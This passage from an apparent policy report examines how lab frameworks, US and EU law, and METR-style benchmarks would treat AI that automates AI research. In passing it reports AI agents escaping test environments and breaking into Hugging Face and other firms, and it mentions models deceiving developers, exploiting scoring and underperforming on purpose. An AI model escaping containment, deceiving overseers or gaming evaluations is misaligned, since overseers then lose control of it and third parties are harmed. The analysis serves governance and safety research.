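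If Anthropic could not meet the ASL-3 security standard in time, it could use temporary measures that gave the same level of assurance. But it would not train other models as capable as the one that needed the standard. To enforce this, it would track each new model during training and pause the run if the model reached the same level of capability. As a last resort, it would delete the model it could not protect.

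Version 3.0 dropped Anthropic's commitment to pause even if rivals did not. It separates Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which the company no longer promises to follow alone. Anthropic cited a collective action problem, arguing that if one developer pauses while others continue with weaker protections, the least careful developers set the pace and the careful ones can no longer do safety research at the frontier. It said this had not happened yet but was likely enough to prepare for.

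Chris Painter of METR, who had read a draft, told *Time* that he was concerned about the loss of fixed thresholds. He warned that danger might grow gradually without any single moment that raises alarm.

Anthropic's reason is also weaker than it appears, because the old policy already allowed for careless rivals. A footnote let the company lower its required safeguards if a competitor had passed, or was about to pass, a threshold without equivalent protections, and this posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic would then have had to acknowledge the overall level of risk and press the US government to regulate. The company could have kept the pause as the default and used this exception when a rival forced it to, but Version 3.0 makes continuing the default and allows a delay only as an exception.

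Anthropic must still delay in two scenarios. In the first, it has a model that meets the research threshold, or will have one imminently, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon follow. It must then delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer has a significant lead. In the second, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor at that level can make such an argument. It must then delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.

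Neither scenario covers a close race with a careless competitor, which Anthropic expects may arise. The duty also requires "clear" or "strong" evidence about other companies, so it does not apply when the evidence is uncertain. Anthropic acknowledges that it will often lack the information to tell which scenario applies. In 2025, by contrast, missing evidence about Anthropic's own models counted against the company. Anthropic remains free to pause in other circumstances and has written that it would strongly consider doing so.

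Crossing the threshold is certain to add a requirement for outside review. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months. If a report covers a model over the threshold and omits information that a reasonable outside safety researcher would consider important, Anthropic must show a nearly unredacted version to at least one independent reviewer. It asks reviewers to comment publicly within 30 days. Reviewers cannot have a financial interest in the company. They may criticise its reasoning and redactions but cannot block a model.

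The policy also lists broader plans for this stage, such as keeping logs of all critical AI development and having AI search the logs for threats. Many of these plans do not depend on the threshold. Anthropic had launched its ambitious security research projects by April 2026, months before it announced that the threshold had been crossed. A separate roadmap gives detailed targets, which Anthropic describes as public goals rather than hard commitments.

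For self-improvement at the High level, OpenAI specifies only tighter security, such as restricted access to models, round-the-clock monitoring for intrusions and independent audits. At the Critical level, it must halt development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. The framework did not contain such a standard in April 2025, so under its terms OpenAI would have to halt development when a model first reached that level.

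OpenAI has not announced a Critical finding for self-improvement, but the same halt rule applies to cybersecurity, where OpenAI determined on August 7, 2026 that Astra might have reached the Critical level. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that work that met new security requirements continued, while a significant number of other Astra workloads stayed paused until OpenAI could move them to safer environments. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work first. Its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for successful behaviour, was also on hold.

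OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the Critical designation on September 1, and by November 17 the company was releasing two models at that level, GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, to the public. In practice, "halt further development" meant restricting some of the work while OpenAI developed the missing safeguards. This may be a reasonable way to handle cybersecurity, but it is a much milder duty than the wording suggests. A halt triggered by self-improvement would be harder to apply this way, because the dangerous activity would be AI research itself.

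### What OpenAI's August revision changed

On August 18, OpenAI announced that it would revise the framework. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that most of the existing text dates from December 2023 and that the company no longer considered it suitable for the systems it was building.

The changes OpenAI described concern monitoring during training. Previously, it concentrated its monitoring on internal use of frontier models and on the largest reinforcement learning runs. It now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and testing in which a model at least as capable as Sol uses tools. Detectors check the model's internal activity continuously and pass suspicious cases to AI investigators. When a likely breach of a critical security boundary triggers an alert, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they establish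 within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds roughly 20% to the inference compute (the computing used to run models) of the activities it covers.

"At least as capable as Sol" is a simpler threshold than High or Critical because it compares a new model with an existing one. It also applies before anyone has proved a particular danger, which addresses a weakness that the Hugging Face break-in exposed. Constantin reports that, according to Pachocki, OpenAI was not monitoring the model that escaped because it had underestimated the model's abilities. A duty that depends on a company's estimate of a model's abilities can fail to cover the models that most need it, which are those more capable than the company thinks.

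The announcement gave no new definition of either self-improvement level, and in November OpenAI was still classifying models as High or below. OpenAI wrote a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to comply with legal requirements. It has risk tiers for cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control, but none specifically for self-improvement.

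### Who decides, and who can change the rule

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of carrying out the policy, decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that advises on the policy. The board and the trust must approve a risk report only if the decision to go ahead rests largely on the argument that Anthropic adds little to the risk that other developers already create. The trust can request an outside review at any time, and it must approve the reviewers. At least 200 employees see the full risk report, and staff can report violations anonymously.

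At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group of company leaders reviews the evidence and recommends what to do. The chief executive, or a person they name, makes the final decision and can accept the remaining risk. OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms and can act without its advice. The board can reverse a decision, but no one outside the company has to agree that a model is below the Critical threshold. Google DeepMind also leaves the judgement to internal governance bodies, which decide whether the safety case is good enough.

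The companies that apply the thresholds can also change them. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. Anthropic revised version 3.0 of its policy four times in less than five months, and two of those revisions made the definition of the research threshold more precise. Outsiders cannot prevent a change, but Anthropic has to publish every new version, with a record of the differences, by the day it takes effect.

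OpenAI's leadership decides on changes to its framework after a recommendation from the Safety Advisory Group. OpenAI can also lower its safeguard requirements without changing the thresholds if it can rigorously confirm that another developer has released a High or Critical system without comparable protections. It must first judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also acknowledge the change publicly, remain more protective than the other developer and share information to support that claim. These conditions are stricter than a simple right to match a competitor, but OpenAI itself judges whether it has met the most important one, the effect on overall risk.

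The Critical level may never apply as written. In the 2025 document that sets out the halt, OpenAI also wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical. Revising a rule as knowledge improves is sensible, and revision made Anthropic's definition clearer. But the company that would have to halt its own research also decides what requires a halt, so it can change a threshold that it sees approaching.

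## What current laws and bills attach duties to

AI laws in California, New York and the European Union apply when a developer uses enough compute to train a model, earns enough revenue, or has a model that a regulator has designated (formally placed under stricter rules). No law in these places imposes a duty because AI has taken over a company's research.

The California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025), known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. New York's RAISE Act, as amended by a bill that the New York State Assembly (2026) took up last January, takes effect on January 1, 2027. The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots, since August 2025. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues, 2025), a voluntary companion to the Act, mentions automated AI research only as something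 to consider when assessing other risks.

Two proposals in the US Congress take opposite approaches. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a discussion draft from June, mostly follows California law. A bill that Sanders and Casar summarise in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* would ban AI that can automate AI research.

| Law or proposal | Trigger | Models used only inside the company | Automated AI research |
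|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | More than 10^26 training operations; most duties also require revenue above $500 million | Developer manages the risk and sends summaries to the state | Not named |
| RAISE Act (from 2027) | Same as SB 53 | Same, on a schedule the state agrees to | Not named |
| EU AI Act and code | Presumption above 10^25 training operations, or designation | Disputed for models not yet released | Named in the code as a possible source of risk |
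| Great American AI Act (draft) | More than 10^26 operations and revenue above $50 million; more duties above $500 million | Developer manages the risk and can report it to a federal agency | Not named |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (bill) | Any one of six traits | Banned too | The first of the six traits |

### California and New York

SB 53 covers "frontier models", which are general-purpose models that took more than 10^26 operations (individual calculations) to train, counting any later fine-tuning. Developers of these models must publish and follow a safety framework if they and their affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. The framework must describe the thresholds the developer uses to judge whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk.

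The law defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that a single incident will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve a model helping to make a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. The list does not include faster research, so a company would have to consider it only if it could lead to one of these dangers, for example if the company's research agents could escape control because people no longer reviewed most of their work.

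SB 53 covers models that a company never releases, though less fully. A company must publish a transparency report when it deploys a model, but "deploy" means making the model available to a third party, so models kept in-house are exempt from this requirement. The company's framework must still describe how it reviews risks before using a model extensively internally, and how it handles a model that gets around oversight. The company must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses.

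California is most likely to learn from these summaries that AI is doing a company's research. However, the summaries are confidential, and a company can leave out research automation if its assessment doesn't cover it. SB 53 also gives the office no power to make a company slow down or spend more on safety.

Companies must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, but the definition is narrow. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, nobody died or was injured, and the damage was presumably far below $1 billion, so the only category that might apply covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls. The deception must also occur outside a test designed to provoke it and show a materially higher catastrophic risk. The federal draft would count any loss of control of a frontier model, which fits the break-in much better.

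New York's law copies most of California's, with some stricter details. Companies have 72 hours to report an incident, and the state must agree to the schedule for internal-use summaries. New York's new AI office, part of the state's financial regulator, may share those summaries with other government bodies. California's law explicitly allows such sharing for incident and whistleblower reports but doesn't mention the summaries.

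New York softened its RAISE Act before the law took effect. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the amendment replaced a compute-based definition of a large developer with California's revenue test. The amendment also cut the maximum penalties by nine tenths, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The governor negotiated the changes with lawmakers and signed them on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

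The revenue test creates a gap for research automation in both states. A start-up that sold nothing and used AI only to build better AI could have the world's most automated laboratory and still not count as a large developer. It would have no duty to publish a framework or report on internal use, unless it belonged to a group with enough revenue.

### The European Union

The AI Act reserves its heaviest duties, which include assessing and reducing "systemic risk", for general-purpose models that it classes as posing such risk. A model qualifies if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act presumes if training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure. The European Commission can also designate a model below that level, based on criteria that include benchmark results, the model's autonomy and the tools it can use. Skill at AI research isn't a listed criterion,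 but it could count as evidence under these.

The Act's introductory recitals, which guide how courts read the law but create no duties, mention models that train other models as a possible risk. FAR.AI's *The EU Code of Practice* lists four risks that every signatory to the code of practice must manage: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The code's appendix is more explicit than the recitals, naming the ability to automate AI research and development among the capabilities that may contribute to such risks. It also connects loss of control with models that create or improve other AI on their own.

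A company that signs the code therefore has to consider research automation, but the code doesn't set a level of automation that triggers further duties. A company can also decline to sign and show in another way that it complies with the Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) of Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, count SB 53 and the code among several recent legal frameworks that address loss of control. Such frameworks mostly cover research automation indirectly, through that risk.

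It is less clear whether the EU rules apply to a model used only inside a company. One recital suggests that the duties should not apply to purely internal processes that a company doesn't need for its products, but adds that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties. The Act also excludes research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market.

This exclusion became important after agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of test environments and into other organisations' systems. The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* (2026) reported in October that the Commission had asked both companies how they contain and test their models, and that some lawyers thought the research exemption put such tests beyond the law's reach. On December 4, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open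 formal investigations as early as that month.

The lawyers' reading has support in the text, since the exclusion mentions testing. But the exclusion doesn't cover testing "in real world conditions", and the agents reached real companies. The companies that ran the tests could reply that the Act defines such testing as a trial of an AI system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory, and that they meant their tests to stay inside one. Their position would be weaker for any model already on sale.

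For research automation, the dispute matters more than the outcome of these two cases, because companies can use their newest models for research well before releasing them. If the exemption covers all of that work, the EU's duties would begin only after a model had helped build its successor.

### Why compute thresholds miss research automation

Compute is a convenient trigger because a developer can estimate it before training begins. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to review the law's definitions every year, starting by January 1, 2027, and to favour simple definitions that developers can apply in advance and outsiders can verify. The acceleration factor currently meets none of these three criteria. METR needed 11 weeks inside Anthropic to estimate it, and could only do so after the speed-up had happened.

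Compute also roughly indicates who can afford to comply. The Institute for Law and AI's *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* puts the cost of training with 10^26 operations at about $100 million in 2023, when lawmakers first proposed that compute threshold. Any company that spends that much can also pay for lawyers and safety tests. But the cost falls as chips improve, and newer "reasoning" models have complicated the link between training compute and ability.

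On December 4, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Public estimates had typically been too high, so outsiders relying on them would have been wrong about which models the law covered.

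A Claude model trained with less than 10^26 operations isn't a "frontier model" under SB 53. Anthropic would owe no transparency report for it and no summary of the risks from using it internally, and the law would only encourage the company to report an incident. Kaplan wrote "most", which leaves open that some models exceeded the threshold. If one did, Anthropic is a frontier developer, and its safety staff have whistleblower protections that also cover its smaller models. But the law would not cover a company that kept every model below the threshold, even if it had the most capable model in the world.

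The EU's lower threshold would cover many of these models. For example, a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations is above the EU threshold but below California's. But any fixed threshold will miss more capable models as algorithms improve, and the more successfully a company automates its research, the faster this can happen. In the example from Anthropic's policy, algorithmic efficiency triples every year. At that rate, a company can match a 10^26 model with 10^25 operations after about 25 months. If AI then doubles the overall pace of progress without any extra growth in compute, efficiency grows 27-fold a year and the same tenfold drop in compute takes about eight months.

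Training compute also excludes the compute that research agents use, so running ten thousand copies of a model to design experiments adds nothing to that model's training total. SB 53 doesn't specify what to count when a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* describes an alternative trigger based on a company's total spending on AI research or compute, including the compute for running models. That trigger would still count the compute if a company moved its chips from training to automated research, but it couldn't distinguish this move from hiring more people and buying more chips.

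### Three legal techniques

SB 53 makes a large developer's published framework legally enforceable. A developer that fails to comply with its framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only the state's Attorney General can seek. If a framework promised an outside review once AI doubled the pace of progress, skipping that review would break the law, even though the statute doesn't mention research automation.

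This spares legislators from defining a threshold that even Anthropic has found difficult to define, but it leaves the choice to the company. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has no tier for self-improvement. If it is the only document that counts as OpenAI's framework under SB 53, the thresholds in the company's voluntary *Preparedness Framework* may have no legal force. A company can also rewrite a threshold it is about to cross, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

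The $1 million penalty is also small, at 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company that counts as large. The AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover. SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about compliance with a framework, but it exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time. This exemption would protect a company that honestly underestimated how much AI had sped up its research.

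The AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk unless the developer shows otherwise. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has passed this threshold or will do so, and can argue at the same time that the model is an exception. If the Commission isn't convinced, the duties apply.

A presumption is useful when the evidence is uncertain, because it determines who loses if nobody can prove the point. For instance, if a regulator had to prove that Anthropic's pace had doubled, METR's wide range of estimates would help the company. If the law presumed a doubling whenever an independent evaluator's central estimate was at least twofold, the company would have to show that its true pace was lower. It has the data to do so, which is a good reason to put the burden on it. But a careful company with poor records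 could become subject to duties it doesn't deserve.

Legislators can also pass a law that takes effect only when a stated condition is met. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* proposes "automatability triggers", under which a regulation takes effect only once AI can cheaply do most of the work of complying with it. In its sample clause, a ban on exporting models that make it much easier to engineer a pathogen would begin one month after the Secretary of Commerce determined that an automated test could identify such models. The test would have to wrongly flag no more than 1% of harmless models, miss no more than 1% of dangerous ones, and cost at most $10,000 per model.

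This proposal's condition is automated compliance rather than automated research, but the two may arrive close together because testing models, searching for security flaws and writing reports use many of the same skills as AI research. A law requiring companies to report on research automation could therefore become cheap to obey at about the time it became useful. A duty to slow down would remain costly, because AI can't shorten a mandatory wait, such as the six months in the proposal's example.

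The proposal acknowledges that dangerous abilities could arrive before the tools for complying, in which case the law would start too late. The sample clause also takes effect only if an official makes a finding, and it sets no deadline for doing so, so a government that opposed the law could block it by never making the finding. A legislator could guard against this by adding a date on which the law takes effect anyway.

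### Federal action and proposals in the United States

The main federal measure so far concerns the release of models. An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that gives the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but days later the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models for several weeks. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the result is a licensing system in practice. Early access is tied to a planned release, so a company that keeps a model for its own research has no release date to trigger it.

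LeoDex's *Senator Banks urges Trump administration to evaluate autonomous AI systems* reports that Republican Senator Jim Banks supported the order and asked federal agencies to evaluate AI that can improve itself without human oversight. He called for voluntary testing rather than a new duty.

The Great American AI Act, drafted by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would require large developers to assess risks before using a model internally. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal agency, would set up a confidential channel for reports on those risks, and licensed outside organisations would audit the developers. The $1 million penalty would apply separately to each day of a continuing violation. The draft doesn't mention research automation, but it would let the Commerce Department set thresholds for assessing catastrophic risk, and the department might add one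 for automated research. That power would expire after three years, as would the transparency rules unless Congress renewed them.

IFP wants Congress to pass a law requiring companies to disclose how they manage the risks of automated research. The AI Risk Evaluation Act, a bill before the U.S. Senate from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would set up federal testing of advanced AI, in part to help Congress determine whether AI could reach superintelligence or escape human oversight. The testing would produce evidence for a future trigger.

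The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled on September 23, 2026, would ban AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. It would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules. Individuals who broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". Perrigo (2026), in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*, reports that a British bill would also ban superintelligence.

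The American bill covers research automation in its list of six "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), an opinion piece in a libertarian magazine, quotes the first as the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. The bill would ban developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with even one of these traits, including inside a company. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), other traits include the ability to deceive humans and to help design weapons of mass destruction.

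Reason argues that the bill would outlaw AI that companies already use. The sponsors' announcement of the bill described today's models as able to "automate research to build smarter AI". The objection is strong if automating part of the research is enough, but if the bill means the entire process, today's models probably fall short because people still set the direction. The quoted wording doesn't specify which, and it gives no baseline or number for "greatly accelerate", so a court would have to decide whether doubling the pace was enough.

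Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but did not endorse the ban and called for a more measured approach. President Trump, whose signature any bill would normally need, describes AI as a race that the United States must win.

In November, a day after METR published its estimate for Anthropic, Casar posted "Ban RSI" (recursive self-improvement) on X. He then proposed a "skinny bill" that would ban only RSI until people had better control of the situation, and thought it might attract some Republicans. When asked how it would work, he pointed to the larger bill, but Reason found that that bill uses the term only once and doesn't define it.

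A narrower bill would therefore need its own definition. A ban on models capable of self-improvement would have the same problem as the larger bill, because products on sale may already have that capacity. A ban on a particular use, such as letting agents train a new frontier model without human approval, would let companies keep selling their models and know in advance what to avoid. But companies might comply by having an employee approve whatever the agents proposed, so the bill would have to specify what that employee must understand and be able to stop.

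## Testing how much research work models can do alone

A law aimed at models that can do AI research needs a test of that ability. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the best-known candidate, the time horizon. This is the length of task, measured in skilled human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. By November 2026, METR put the time horizon of the best public models at about a working week. But in October, OpenAI's agents finished fewer than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks that the company's own researchers gave them. A gap this large makes it hard to choose a threshold.

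### How METR computes a time horizon

METR uses tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity that a computer can mark. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it pays skilled professionals, with about five years of experience on average, to do the tasks as fast as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, which limits the effect of one very slow person. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses estimates.

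METR then connects a model to agent software, which lets it run commands and see the results. The model attempts each task six times, within limits on time and tokens (the pieces of text it reads and writes). Reviewers look for runs in which the model got credit by exploiting the scoring instead of doing the task. The process takes at least one to two weeks.

Finally, METR fits a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to the results:

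$$P(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

P(t) is the chance that the model completes a task that takes a person time t, h is the 50% time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Solving for t gives the METR (2026) formula for the horizon at any success rate p, h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β). For 80%, this is h × (1/4)^(1/β).

Suppose a model succeeds in 80% of its attempts at one-hour tasks, 50% at four-hour tasks and 20% at sixteen-hour tasks. A curve with h = 4 hours and β = 1 passes through all three points, so the model's 50% horizon is four hours and its 80% horizon is one hour. If its success rate fell more steeply with task length (β = 2), the 50% horizon would still be four hours but the 80% horizon would be two hours.

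Some work is worth handing over only if the AI succeeds at least 98% of the time. With β = 1, the curve gives a 98% horizon of about five minutes for this model, but that estimate is unreliable. METR (2026) estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take around 300 highly varied tasks at each length.

A time horizon measures the difficulty of a task, and agents usually finish much faster than people. A 50% success rate is an average across tasks, and an agent's chance of success on a particular task can be much higher or lower. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

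### The latest figures and the limit of the test

The 2025 paper put the horizon of OpenAI's o3 at around 110 minutes and found that the frontier horizon had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) updated METR's measurements. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports a doubling time of roughly 3.6 months and a horizon of about a working week for recent models, including GPT-6 Astra. At that rate, a rule triggered by each doubling would apply about three times a year, rather than once or twice at the earlier rate.

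Progress on these tests has been hard to forecast, even for specialists. In January 2026, Cotra forecast that the longest 50% horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours (her median estimate), with about a one-in-five chance that it would exceed 40 hours. In March, she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that her forecasts for software engineering already felt much too conservative. A legislator who chose a 40-hour threshold in January, expecting to have years to prepare, might have had only ten months to do so.

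By spring, METR's tasks had become too easy to measure the best models reliably. In March, METR tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and could only estimate its horizon as "at least" 16 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. Tokenfeed, an AI news site, counted only five very long tasks among the 228 in the test. When a model completes nearly every task, there are too few failures to estimate the task length at which its success rate drops to 50%. METR now marks every measurement above 16 hours on these tasks as unreliable.

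The table converts the intervals for three models into time, using the 3.6-month doubling time.

| Model | 50% time horizon | 95% interval | Progress the interval spans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 1 h 49 min to 20 h 25 min | 13 months |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 h | 5.3 to 66 h | 13 months |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | at least 16 h | 8.5 to 55 h | 10 months |

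If a law had set the threshold at 40 hours, Opus 4.6 could have triggered a rule in February that required only that a model had plausibly crossed it. Neither Opus 4.6 nor Mythos would have triggered a rule that required the whole interval to lie above 40 hours. At the current rate of progress, the two rules could be triggered close to a year apart.

METR's November update added much longer tasks, which should raise the limit. But long tasks are expensive to build and to time, so their lengths are more often estimates. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic error in the human times as large as the usual difference between two people would shift every horizon by a factor of 2.3. Counting people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out, would raise horizons by 28% to 47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of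 the analysis.

A rule based on the trend would therefore rest on stronger evidence than a rule based on one model's score, but it would be triggered later because a trend takes several models to establish. Multiplying task length by the same factor also doesn't always add the same amount of difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 26 models and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A horizon can therefore double faster for a while just because models have reached a range where longer tasks are only slightly harder.

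### Benchmarks built from AI research

METR's tasks include RE-Bench, a direct test of AI research engineering released in November 2024. It has seven open-ended machine learning problems, such as making a program run faster. The best agents scored four times as high as human experts when each had two hours, but the experts gained more from extra time. They were narrowly ahead with eight hours and scored twice as high as the agents with 32 hours.

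OpenAI built two other early tests. MLE-bench (October 2024) consists of 75 past competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the most accurate predictive model. OpenAI's o1-preview earned at least a bronze medal in 17% of them, or 34% when it had eight tries at each. PaperBench (April 2025) measures how well a model can reproduce 20 machine learning papers without the original code. The best model at launch, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 21%. On a few of the papers, machine learning PhDs scored 41% after 48 hours of work.

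These scores describe models that are long out of date. In March 2026, Cotra called the set of METR tasks that includes RE-Bench nearly saturated, meaning that it was barely useful for comparing the best models. Developers have moved on to longer tasks. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* cites Anthropic's own report that Mythos Preview completed two of three AI research tasks that would each take an expert more than 40 hours. Three tasks are too few for a legal finding, because a model with only a 20% chance of completing each would complete at least two about one time in ten.

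Models do much worse on tasks whose answers take judgement to mark. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee, Hong reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026). The six included the top two models on Epoch AI's capability index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score.

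Developers can train models on tasks with checkable answers as well as test them that way, which helps explain the difference. Tests of judgement are therefore likely to stay useful for longer, and they are closer to the work people still do in AI research, such as deciding which experiments are worth running. But they rely on expert markers' opinions, which a company could dispute in court more easily than an automatic score.

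### OpenAI's results on its own research tasks

A company can avoid the artificiality of benchmarks by measuring its agents on real work, as OpenAI did in November 2026. Between March and October, the agents' unaided success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours. EconoTimes reports that it also rose from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

Drawing METR's curve through the middle of each range gives a rough time horizon for this work. By this estimate, the 50% horizon rose from about 50 minutes in March to 2.2 hours in October, doubling about every five months. That is slower than on METR's tasks, and the October figure is only about a twentieth of a working week. The 80% horizon in October was about 16 minutes. These numbers are crude because there are only two points for each month, but *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) reaches a similar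 result. Naam's figures imply an 80% horizon of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. He estimates that horizons projected from benchmarks are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one for comparable models, and 41 times as long as Google's.

Naam concludes that the benchmark charts are badly misleading about what AI can do. They are if people read them as forecasts of how much work a company can hand over, but part of the gap comes from how people count hours. METR times people who are new to a project, while a researcher who knows the code might finish the same work much faster, so a two-hour task inside OpenAI could count as much longer on METR's scale. METR also writes complete instructions for its tasks, while a researcher's request may be vague or even impossible to carry out, as critics of Naam's comparison pointed out.

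OpenAI's success rate would be difficult to use in a law. For its September figures, OpenAI had an AI system judge whether each task had succeeded, and left out tasks with uncertain outcomes. The overall rate also depends on what researchers ask for. With success rates of 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing serving code, a company that split its requests evenly between them would have an overall rate of 52%. If monitoring rose to 80% of requests, the overall rate would rise to 68% without any improvement in the agents. The rate could also fall as agents improved, because researchers would trust them with harder work.

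### What a rule would have to specify

The main advantage of a capability test is that a tester can measure a model's time horizon before the company has used the model for much research, whereas the pace of progress changes only afterwards. Outsiders can also run the test without seeing a company's internal data, but they need access to the model. METR tests only the models it has time for. During 2026 it listed Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.3 among the recent models for which it had no published horizon. A law would have to make a particular body responsible for testing every model the law covers, including those a company keeps for its own use.

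A long time horizon does not show that AI has taken over any research. METR warns that doubling the horizon doesn't double the degree of automation, because an agent that fails half as often may fail in more complicated ways that take people longer to fix. Estimating the effect on research speed would require data on how long people spend writing instructions, waiting for agents and checking their output. A test score is therefore a better trigger for a light duty, such as reporting how the company uses the model, than for an obligation to slow down. Heavier duties could depend on evidence of use, such as the company's spending on agents per researcher.

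Even a light duty needs a precise test, because the same model can get very different scores on different sets of tasks. When METR changed its task set in January 2026, GPT-5's horizon rose by 55% and that of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, though the models themselves had not changed (METR, 2026). The estimated doubling time since 2024 also fell, from 109 days to 89. If a law allowed any reasonable set of tasks, whether a model was over the threshold could depend on which set the tester chose.

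If the tasks never changed, the test would saturate and developers could train on leaked tasks. A better rule would keep the tasks secret, replace them on a schedule and define the threshold relative to a named model. It could, for example, cover any model whose time horizon is at least four times that of Claude Opus 4.5 on the same tasks. The tester would run both models whenever the tasks changed, so a harder or easier set would affect both. The ratio would still depend somewhat on the mix of task lengths, and the test would still fail if a model underperformed on purpose.

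The success rate a threshold requires matters as much as the number of hours. In the earlier example, the model with β = 1 meets a four-hour threshold at 50% success but reaches only one hour at 80%. A 50% rate gives an earlier warning and is easier to measure, while 80% is closer to the reliability people need before they hand over work.

Agent software can change which model scores higher. With the basic agent that OpenAI built for PaperBench, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 21% and o1 scored 13%. With a version that pushed models to keep working until their time ran out, o1 rose to 24% and Claude fell to 16%. A rule that required one standard agent would make results comparable, but those results could understate what a model can do when a company runs it with better software. The tester could instead use several agents, including the company's own, and count the best result.

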